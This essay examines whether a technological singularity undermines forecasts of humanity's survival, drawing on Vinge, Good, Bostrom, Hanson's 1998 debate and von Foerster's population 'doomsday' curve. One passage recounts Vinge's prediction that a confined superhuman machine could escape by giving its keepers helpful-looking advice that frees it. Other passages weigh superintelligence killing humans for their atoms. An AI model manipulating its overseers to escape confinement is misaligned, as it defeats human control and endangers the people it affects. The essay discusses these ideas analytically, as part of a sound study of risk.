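# Whether a technological singularity makes forecasts of humanity's long-run survival unreliable

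## What a singularity is and what a survival forecast says

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. Writers disagree about whether it would be sudden, and about whether people living before it could know anything useful about what comes after. The second disagreement matters for estimates of how long humanity will last, because these cover centuries or millennia. If a singularity comes early in that span, most of the forecast concerns the world after it. Some writers conclude that we cannot judge humanity's prospects past that point with any present framework. Others reply that how far ahead an observer can forecast depends on what they know at the time, and changes as they learn.

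### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its present form. The remark is one sentence long and does not mention superhuman machines, make any claim about prediction, or say what would replace the present way of life.

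In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could presumably do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The argument works only if each generation of machines can find worthwhile improvements without the task getting harder too quickly. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that growth assumptions of this sort lack adequate support. Whether a singularity will happen is therefore in dispute, but we can still ask how one would affect forecasts.

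Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," which, according to Gizmodo, people who quote the paper almost always leave out. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. This is a rough survival forecast, since it gives two outcomes and says what decides between them.

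The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word to Good's machines. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event and observed that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw several routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Based on the steady improvement of hardware, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also claimed, more troublingly for forecasters, that the singularity is a point where "our old models must be discarded", because the minds driving events would differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of animals. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes.

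The term has since taken on several meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine, including the point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, and progress that becomes infinite at a finite date (which he thought hardly anyone believed in). AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, describes the term as inconsistent and no longer much used by researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers still discuss the idea itself, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes AI that can do the work of human researchers and so compress decades of progress into years or months.

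### Three claims under one name

For forecasting, the most useful classification of these meanings comes from *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short comment on Vinge's essay. It distinguishes three things that people had been calling a singularity. Verticality is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. (In lower case, the word also means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task.) Unpredictability is a point after which people "can predict nothing", except possibly what follows directly from the laws of physics.

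Vinge seemed to hold all three, but Bostrom gave cases in which one could be true without another. Mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that build nearly anything molecule by molecule, might bring very fast progress without superintelligence. A superintelligence without nanotechnology could not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, though it might still change important features of the world in a very short time.

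Only Unpredictability is directly about forecasting. The other two describe events, and someone who comes to believe in either can use that belief to revise their estimates. Getting from either one to Unpredictability requires a further premise, such as that change will be too fast for any model to track, or that nobody can anticipate a mind cleverer than their own. Those premises may be true, but they need their own defence, which is easy to miss when "singularity" means both the event and our inability to forecast what follows.

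Bostrom also stressed how strong the third claim is. If it is true, people not only know little about the world after a singularity but also could not find out more, so even a modest amount of knowledge would refute it. The slightly weaker version that matters for decisions, here called the unpredictability thesis, is that people living before a singularity cannot have useful knowledge of what comes after it. In the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom proposed keeping "singularity" for the event, whether or not anyone can predict its result, and calling the limit of foresight "the horizon". A prediction horizon is the furthest point about which a given observer, with given knowledge, can make useful forecasts. The distinction is sensible because whether a singularity creates such a horizon becomes a question to investigate rather than something true by definition.

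Nine years later, in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly sorted writers into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong one. Accelerating Change, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's school, is close to Verticality. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, and its strong claim is that this progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when new inventions will arrive. The Intelligence Explosion is Good's feedback loop, which would explain how Superintelligence comes about. The Event Horizon is Vinge's school. Its core claim is only that smarter minds will make the future very strange, and its strong claim is that the future after them is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what they would do requires being at least as smart as they are.

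Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. So "belief in the singularity" can mean either unusual confidence in long-range forecasts or the view that such forecasts are worthless.

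### What a survival forecast states

Human extinction means that no humans remain. Existential risk is a broader term that also covers the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom (2002) introduced the concept in *Existential Risks*, defining it as a risk that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanent tyranny or technological stagnation could qualify even if billions of people went on living.

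His choice of "Earth-originating intelligent life" over "humanity" can determine whether the outcome of a singularity counts as survival, though it makes little difference for an asteroid strike. If machines replaced human beings and went on to build a civilisation of great worth, humans would be extinct, yet intelligent life from Earth would have survived and perhaps prospered. Vinge described a world whose nearest equivalents to humans are not flesh and blood. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of such a future could give opposite answers about whether humanity survives it, so a forecast has to state whose survival it concerns.

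For extinction in the narrow sense there is a standard piece of mathematics, borrowed from the study of lifetimes. The hazard rate, h, is the chance of extinction per year (or per century), given survival up to then. Over a short interval of length dt the chance of getting through is 1 − h·dt. The chance of getting through a long period is the product of many such factors, and as the intervals shrink the product becomes an exponential:

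S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The survival function S(t) is the probability that humanity still exists at time t. The integral is the accumulated hazard, which for a constant rate is the rate multiplied by the number of years.

Suppose the hazard is 0.001 a year, or roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year. After a century, the accumulated hazard is 0.1 and the probability of survival is exp(−0.1), about 90 percent. After a thousand years, it is exp(−1), about 37 percent. Now suppose a singularity at year 100 changes the hazard. If the hazard falls to 0.00001 a year, the accumulated hazard at year 1,000 is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, and the probability of survival is about 90 percent. If the hazard rises to 0.01 a year, the accumulated hazard is 0.1 + 9 = 9.1, and the probability of survival is about one in 9,000.

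Both calculations are the same for the first century, so even perfect knowledge of present dangers would not help anyone choose between them. This is why a singularity is a much bigger problem for a thousand-year forecast than for a ten-year one. The transition may also be dangerous in itself. Even one brief episode with a 10 percent chance of extinction multiplies every later value of S(t) by 0.9.

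S(t) measures only survival, so a society that survives forever with its prospects ruined counts as a full success. A forecast of existential risk therefore also needs an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

### Three meanings of "unreliable"

People who call survival forecasts unreliable may mean only that the forecasts are very uncertain. Someone who gives equal weight to the low and high hazards in the example should put survival to year 1,000 at about 45 percent, the average of the two results. That forecast leaves the outcome very uncertain, but it might still be the best anyone can make, just as 50 percent is the best forecast for a fair coin. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts the ideas of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used the term "singular points" for places where a tiny deviation decides a large outcome. He compared them to a watershed between two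 valleys, where a traveller cannot predict which valley he will descend into but knows that there are two and may know both well.

The probability in a survival forecast measures what people have reason to believe. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to base decisions on what they know when they make them. An uncertain forecast can therefore be reasonable even if later knowledge overturns it.

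Bad calibration is a different fault. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10 percent chance happens, and likewise for other percentages. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely, and none came. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had put too much faith in rational calculation. This does not establish that his forecasting got worse in the atomic age, because it is one man's record as a friend remembered it, and extremely likely events sometimes fail to occur. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union somewhere between one in three and even. The fact that the war did not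 happen can hardly show, by itself, that he was wrong.

Judging calibration requires many forecasts with known results, and there are none for human extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it did. Bostrom points out that betting on extinction would also be foolish, because the winner could not collect. Most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Evidence of calibration therefore has to come from other questions, and it is unclear whether skill on those carries over to a world that superhuman minds have remade.

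The most radical complaint is that nobody can frame the forecast properly, because the relevant outcomes or concepts are missing. In 1900, even a careful forecaster could not have listed nuclear war as a possible cause of human extinction. Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in his own catalogue of extinction scenarios, reasoning that it would be foolish to feel confident of having imagined all the significant risks. This entry reserves some probability for what the list omits, but it is little help in deciding how much to reserve and no help in deciding what to do about those risks. Missing concepts are harder to allow for. If a singularity produces beings to whom "human" and "extinct" do not clearly apply, the question itself may need replacing before anyone can put a probability on the answer.

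The unpredictability thesis best fits this last complaint, but its defenders can easily end up supporting it with evidence for the others. Wide disagreement among estimates is a sign of uncertainty, and a run of failed predictions is a sign of poor calibration, but neither shows that useful knowledge is impossible. Forecasting survival also requires very little detail about the future. A person may be unable to picture life after a singularity and still have grounds for thinking that humans are more likely to survive one version of it than another.

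People forecast survival by conceptual argument, by fitting growth curves, by extrapolating from past survival, by reasoning about how intelligent agents behave, and by asking experts. Each method has to be checked against all three complaints, because a method can hold up well against one and still be open to another.

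## Vinge's argument that existing models fail, and the replies of 1998

Vinge expected existing models to fail because they describe a world in which human beings do the thinking. He never set out his case as a formal argument, but his 1993 essay and later interviews suggest these steps:

1. Forecasts of humanity's future rest on models of change that human minds drive.
2. Once superhuman minds exist, they will drive change instead.
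3. Superhuman minds would stand to us as we stand to goldfish, so we cannot understand what they would do.
4. Nobody can make useful forecasts about a world without understanding what drives it.
5. People living before a singularity therefore cannot make useful forecasts about what comes after it.

The claim that forecasts rest on human-driven change looks too broad, since astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth without knowing anything about politics. But a superintelligence might be able to deflect an asteroid, or might choose not to, so even the danger from asteroids would depend on its decisions.

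Vinge explained why superhuman minds would take over by comparing how fast animals, people and machines can solve problems. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can try out plans in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would bring another jump.

The goldfish comparison depends on which kind of superhuman mind we mean. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running at high speed, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. A sped-up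 human would be hard to keep up with but would still have familiar motives, so only strong superhumanity gives much reason to compare us to goldfish. The 1993 essay mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees rather than goldfish, which Vinge used elsewhere. For instance, *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, includes a 2008 interview in which he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing.

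Vinge's evidence that models were already failing came from his fellow science fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". However, novelists need far more detail than survival forecasters do.

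### What Vinge predicted about extinction

The original symposium version of the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, was partly about survival. In the abstract, Vinge (1993) asked whether people could guide events so that humanity survives.

Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. A posthuman world might still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as parts of machines or of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that we would think them insane.

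Vinge also predicted that some precautions would fail. He thought a ban on superhuman machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first, because the competitive advantages are so large. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He also expected confinement to fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it could, over some years of its own time, come up with helpful-looking advice that would set it free.

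Vinge's predictions about bans and rules mostly concern human competition, which existing models cover. His prediction about confinement describes how a weakly superhuman mind would behave, and he reached it by imagining himself in its place. Even for strong superhumanity, he wrote of "our best guesses" about the post-singularity world, and if some guesses are better than others, that world is not completely unpredictable. He compared our position to that of someone starting an avalanche. He wrote that we can make a less hostile outcome more likely by choosing the initial conditions, but that it may not be clear which choice is right.

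### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that people discussing the singularity covered too many topics to examine any one properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge answered all of them. I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were among those who did not comment. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

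Most people who objected to Vinge's argument doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He noticed that the 1998 respondents more often accepted that possibility and instead attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom argued against Unpredictability, the claim that knowledge about the world after a singularity is impossible, by giving examples of what people could predict. A superintelligence would probably start to colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, people should be able to predict some of their behaviour using economic reasoning. He also suggested that the values of the superintelligence's creators would determine where the world ended up, which he called the track hypothesis.

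If any of these predictions is well founded, people can predict something. The unpredictability thesis is harder to refute because it concerns useful knowledge, and knowing about a wave of colonisation is of little use to someone forecasting human survival. Humans might be thriving behind the wave or long dead, and evidence bears on survival only if it makes one outcome more likely than the other.

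The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that to call an event predictable, we only need grounds for giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but people could reasonably give Clinton a much higher chance than Dole. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that we could not make useful predictions of this kind about a world dominated by AI, and he looked to physics and the theory of computation for limits on what any mind could do. He was less sure about forecasting political and economic institutions, which is already hard.

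Dan Clemmensen had defended the unpredictability thesis in an argument with Hanson on the same mailing list that July. He held that nobody can assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably could not work out the temperature of a black hole either, though other people can. Clemmensen answered that he could consult the literature or ask an expert about black holes, but there are no experts on the motives of superintelligences.

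Hanson then pointed out that only a tiny fraction of human knowledge consists of equations derived from first principles. He added that even if people knew nothing now, that would not show they could learn nothing by trying. He thought today's banking experts, for instance, already know things relevant to banking after a singularity, and he offered a mathematical paper of his own as an example of what people could predict. Clemmensen found the paper well reasoned but objected that it assumed, without support, that there would be more than one superintelligence and that they would want to expand. He suggested that any superintelligence might conclude by introspection that all of them would want to merge. He also distrusted the appeal to accumulated human insight, because it had in the past led to a consensus around Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology.

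Clemmensen was right that forecasts of this kind depend on assumptions. But a forecast of what happens if superintelligences compete becomes an ordinary, uncertain forecast once we add a rough probability that they will compete. To defend the unpredictability thesis, he needed to show that nobody could have grounds for thinking competition more or less likely than merging. Describing another possibility does not show this, though it does give us good reason to be less confident in Hanson's conclusions.

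### Whether we are like goldfish

In his own comment, Hanson questioned whether minds form a single scale on which each is a mystery to those well below it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems, which can handle only certain kinds of claim or problem, and general ones, which can eventually handle a huge range. Humans, unlike goldfish, have general language, so if generality is what matters, we are already in the same category as a superhuman mind.

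Hanson conceded that the best account of future minds might require concepts that nobody has yet. But he saw little reason to think that we could not develop such concepts ourselves or have them explained to us, and noted how much people had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious work. However, a forecaster cannot use an explanation that nobody is yet able to give, so we would have to develop the concepts in advance. We would also have to derive particular predictions from a general understanding, which can be difficult even with familiar things. Economists understand a good deal about how stock markets work but cannot say what prices will be next year.

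Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only intuitions, some of them based on an analogy between superhuman minds and computer systems spread over many machines. He also said that a view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, and the superhuman's advantage would lie in an enormous amount of unconscious work. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We could imagine being one fairly easily, but that would not let us predict its intuitions.

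Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, accepted the comparison with lower animals and asked what follows from it. Insects probably do not understand anything in our sense, but their instincts contain a working model of the world. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside humans without knowing what humans think. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some of what posthumans do, at the level of detail that matters to us, while most of their mental life remained beyond our understanding.

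This suits survival forecasting well, since a butterfly can treat a person as a threat without knowing anything about butterfly collecting. But the butterfly's caution evolved over many encounters with large animals, as insects with the wrong instincts died out. Humanity has had no such practice with superhuman minds and might get only one attempt. Finney's successful insects are also a biased sample, since they exclude species that have not thrived beside us.

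Hanson liked Finney's analysis but found something else about ants more disturbing. People have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a marked area, we would love them and their future would be secure. The ants are physically able to do the job, but we have no way of asking them. Humans can understand requests, so Hanson thought that if superhuman minds had no use for us, it would be because we could not do what they wanted, or because something else could do it more cheaply. This points to a possible cause of extinction that has nothing to do with whether we understand superhuman minds. They might understand us perfectly well and have no work for us. (Hanson's reasoning covers only survival through usefulness. People also protect some animals that do nothing for them.)

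Yudkowsky answered Finney by reducing the matter to three questions. Would a superintelligence still care about efficiency, and so need our atoms? Would it consider humans valuable? If so, would it force us to become something greater? If it needed our atoms and did not value us, we would die. Otherwise we would survive, unless a forced upgrade counts as the end of humanity. Yudkowsky said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that the arguments changed every month.

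Answers to the first two questions would be enough for a rough survival forecast. Someone who gave independent, even odds to a superintelligence needing our atoms and to its valuing us would put the chance of extinction at one in four. This estimate is poor because nothing supports the even odds, and it would change if the arguments did. But Yudkowsky knew what he needed to find out to improve it, which put him in a better position than someone who could see nothing beyond the singularity.

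Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen commentators, argued from the theory of computation that no mind could think thoughts that are in principle closed to us. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can do any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to do what such a machine does, at least with pencil and paper. Sullivan therefore compared the difference between us and a superhuman mind to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought it was purely a matter of faith to believe that superhuman minds would differ from ours in that way. He concluded that an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did "given time and data".

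A forecaster may lack both the memory and the time to follow superhuman thought. Sullivan accepted that some ideas might be too big for our memories, and that beings who think a thousand times faster than we do might overwhelm us. At that speed, one year of their thought would take a person a thousand years to work through. A slow computer can reproduce every step of a fast one, but it will finish long after the event it was meant to predict. Sullivan's argument therefore counts against the idea that superhuman thought is incomprehensible in principle, but it does much less to show that we can forecast the results of that thought.

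### Whether the claim ends inquiry

Anders Sandberg, whom the writer Damien Broderick quoted in his contribution, complained that many discussions of the singularity end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after it, just as religious discussions end with "the Will of God". He thought this encouraged a feeling of helplessness. Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke those of his fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the subject. Bostrom called the claim of unpredictability a mental block, and said that if it were true we would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well.

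None of this refutes Vinge, since a belief can have bad effects and still be true, but it does weaken one argument for his view. If clever people had spent decades studying what the world would be like after a singularity and learned nothing, that would be some evidence that there is nothing to learn, but their ignorance is not evidence if they never started because they believed it was pointless.

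Vinge said he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they are unknowable. He found this fun, and in a "soft takeoff", meaning a slow transition, he considered it "a matter of life and death that we do so".

### The weaker claim

By the end of his replies, Vinge was defending the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics and physics to describe a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated description. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. He still preferred the word to "horizon", which another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, favoured.

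This is far weaker than "completely unknowable". It compares the future with the past without specifying how much they differ. A need for a more complicated description also suggests that someone might find one. It supports wider uncertainty about survival, and perhaps some doubt about whether we have the right concepts, but does not rule out useful forecasts.

Vinge never gave up the stronger version, though, and wrote in the same replies that his intuition still supported it. Brand's *Vernor Vinge* summarises a 2007 talk in which Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that what comes after it is unknowable. A year later Vinge told Orban that he leaned more towards "not being able to see beyond" than most people did. He seems to have thought he could defend the weaker version in argument, while the stronger one was a hunch.

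Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and said that they still disagreed about timing. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technological improvement, whereas Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took him to be arguing that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do, and raised two objections. Progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might not yet have added enough to total human brainpower to make a difference. This was a reasonable answer in 1998, but it did not establish how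 fast progress would be once they had.

On 16 September Hanson gave up. He wrote that he had hoped for a specific concept that people could examine, but that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

### Arms races and slow transitions

Vinge doubted that anyone could see past a singularity, but he described one way in which it might kill everyone. He imagined two countries with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever succeeded first would win for good. As each spied on the other with improving technology, the race would come down to a few final hours in which both took very big risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. By contrast, he thought nuclear destruction would probably do little to stop technological progress.

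This is consistent with the unpredictability thesis if the danger lies in what people do before superhuman minds are in charge. Fear, spying and recklessness are familiar from earlier arms races. Someone who knows nothing about the world after the transition can still set an upper limit on the chance of long-run survival, because humanity cannot be more likely to reach a later date than to get through the transition. The thesis gives no lower limit, since the world after the transition might be perfectly safe or immediately fatal. Vinge did not say whether the people in his story die by their own weapons or because of what they have built. If he meant the latter, he was also making a prediction about superhuman minds.

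His remark about life and death is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. It concerned speculation about what superhumans might be like, which can save lives only if it is sometimes partly right. The weaker claim allows for that, especially in a slow transition, when people could correct their ideas by comparing them with the first moderately superhuman minds.

In conference slides titled *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained why the speed of a takeoff matters. A soft takeoff would last for years. A hard one might take less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs, and would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake more than a social change. He thought a hard takeoff might be beyond any rational planning, and he saw very few reasons for hope in one, though he saw some in a soft takeoff. To encourage a soft takeoff, he recommended work on intelligence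 amplification, the use of technology to make people smarter, so that researchers might keep up with events. A friend had warned him that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and might be more dangerous than machines if they became gods, and Vinge accepted this as a real objection.

All of this is advice about survival, and it assumes that humans are more likely to survive one kind of singularity than another. Vinge may have been wrong about that, but he could be right only if people before a singularity can know something useful about what follows it. His advice therefore makes sense only under the weaker claim.

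He sometimes drew hopeful conclusions too. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, Vinge described the posthuman era as beyond human knowing, but argued that its competition need not be deadly. People fear it, he said, because they think of how humans treat animals. He preferred to think of bacteria, which pass useful genes even between very different types, and of business corporations, whose staff and knowledge usually outlast a defeat. In a network of superhuman minds that merge and divide, losers might continue to take part. In the bacterial case, however, the genetic information survives while the individual bacteria die. Even if Vinge's comparison was right, humans could die out while much of their knowledge survived.

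### Futures without a singularity

Vinge could describe the future over thousands of years when he assumed that no superhuman minds would appear. His favourite explanation for why they might not appear was what he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this rule, increasing hardware power from a thousand to a million times some starting level would only double the maximum effectiveness of software. He did not claim that the rule was true. In September 1998 he ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely future, after a very hard takeoff, but joked that it would be foolish to bet.

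He also described signs of whether a singularity was coming. He would bet against one if large software projects kept collapsing and building systems remained a matter of deterministic engineering. If the most powerful systems came to rely on non-deterministic methods, and people began to describe them in biological terms, a singularity was probably on its way. Developers now train large neural networks instead of writing out all their behaviour as rules, which is closer to his second picture. His prediction about the approach to a singularity was sensible, but it doesn't help us forecast the world after one.

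In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vinge sketched three futures of this sort: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, ending in catastrophe; a long golden age; and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. In 1998 he had already called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario" and feared that the 1990s were only a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. He had also expected that a society that rejected radical technology would go through good and bad periods, including collapses of civilisation. His golden age resembles the one the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted, in which people are comfortable and progress has ended. Vinge imagined that it would have software archaeologists digging through programs thousands of years old.

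It makes sense that Vinge could fill in these futures and not the others, since humans remain in charge in all of them and his reason for distrusting existing models does not apply. But a story about the next ten thousand years can be easy to imagine and still very unlikely, so these scenarios are not necessarily reliable forecasts. Vinge put no probabilities of survival on them, and they include outcomes as different as a golden age and a nuclear war.

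They would also cover only part of the question. In 2005 Vinge called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon, then added that it might itself be a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a singularity is 60 percent, and that without one humanity has a 50 percent chance of lasting another thousand years. The futures without a singularity then contribute 20 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If we knew nothing about survival in the futures with one, the total could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. A 10 percent risk of extinction during the transition would lower the top of that range to 74 percent. Narrowing the range further would require some knowledge of what happens after a singularity, or a reason to think that one is less likely.

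## Growth curves that run to infinity at a date

Vinge's evidence that we can't foresee what follows a singularity came mostly from other novelists. Some writers have looked for a singularity in measurements instead. They fit a curve to the history of a quantity such as population or economic output and find that the curve reaches infinity at a particular date, which is called a finite-time singularity. If nobody can calculate anything past that date, it might seem that forecasts of survival have to stop there.

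### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose a quantity N grows in proportion to its own size:

dN/dt = aN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(at)

N₀ is the starting size and a is the growth rate. The doubling time, ln 2/a, is constant. At 2 percent a year, for example, N doubles about every 35 years. N eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of the size, so that dN/dt = bN². This could happen if larger populations produced more inventions, and the inventions made the population grow faster. Dividing by N² and integrating gives

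1/N = 1/N₀ − bt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the time T = 1/(bN₀). If we write C for 1/b, the solution is

N(t) = C/(T − t)

This curve is a hyperbola that goes to infinity at T. If N starts at 1 and T is ten years away, N reaches 2 after five years, 4 after another two and a half, and 8 after another year and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Growth proportional to any power of N above 1, not just the square, reaches infinity at a finite date.

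Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that people who expect a technological singularity often argue only for exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's date of about 2045, for example, marks when an exponential curve passes a level he considers important. Walsh also observes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This matters less for population, which we can count, than for intelligence, which has no agreed unit.

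### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known finite-time singularity comes from a paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in 1960. Many animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete. The three authors suggested that people, who can communicate, might instead form ever larger coalitions against nature, so that a bigger population would grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula by least squares:

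N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from it by about 7 percent. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the authors called this date "doomsday": Friday, 13 November 2026. (It has nothing to do with the anthropic doomsday argument, which reasons from a person's place in the order of human births.)

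Von Foerster and his colleagues described what would happen if population growth continued as it had for two thousand years, but they did not expect the population to become infinite. They joked that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and recommended holding the population constant by reducing the average family to just over two children. Time nevertheless presented von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race".

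The table compares the formula with approximate estimates of the real population at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% a year |

For decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. At about that time, the formula's prediction rose above the actual population. By 2020 it was more than three times too high, and on November 13, 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people.

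The actual growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier, in the mid-1970s, after peaking in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year. The population was still larger than the formula predicted, so it took about another twenty years to fall behind. Anyone who checked only the totals during those years would have thought that the formula still worked, although the growth rate was no longer rising.

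Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because people ran out of food. The average fell from about five children each in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half today, while death rates kept falling. Most of the world has moved towards the small families that von Foerster recommended, largely without the central control he had in mind. The formula made growth depend only on the number of people, so it could not account for a change in how many children they wanted. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, instead attributes the formula's failure to leaving out limited resources. A follow-up, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets a reasonable fit by adding a limit to growth, but that fit does not show that limited resources caused the slowdown.

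The formula would have failed even if people had kept wanting large families. In the spring of 2025 it required the population to double in about nine months, which is impossible because pregnancy takes that long and half the population cannot become pregnant.

### What the error range left out

The margin of 5.5 years measured only how precisely the data fixed the formula's constants. It did not include the chance that growth would stop following the formula. The paper also emphasized how stable its date was. Using the population figures of their own times, it said, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so people in 1960 could do it to within about ten. But it measured those errors against its own fitted date, not against an observed event. The exercise showed that the old data lay close to one curve, which is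 weak evidence about where later data would lie.

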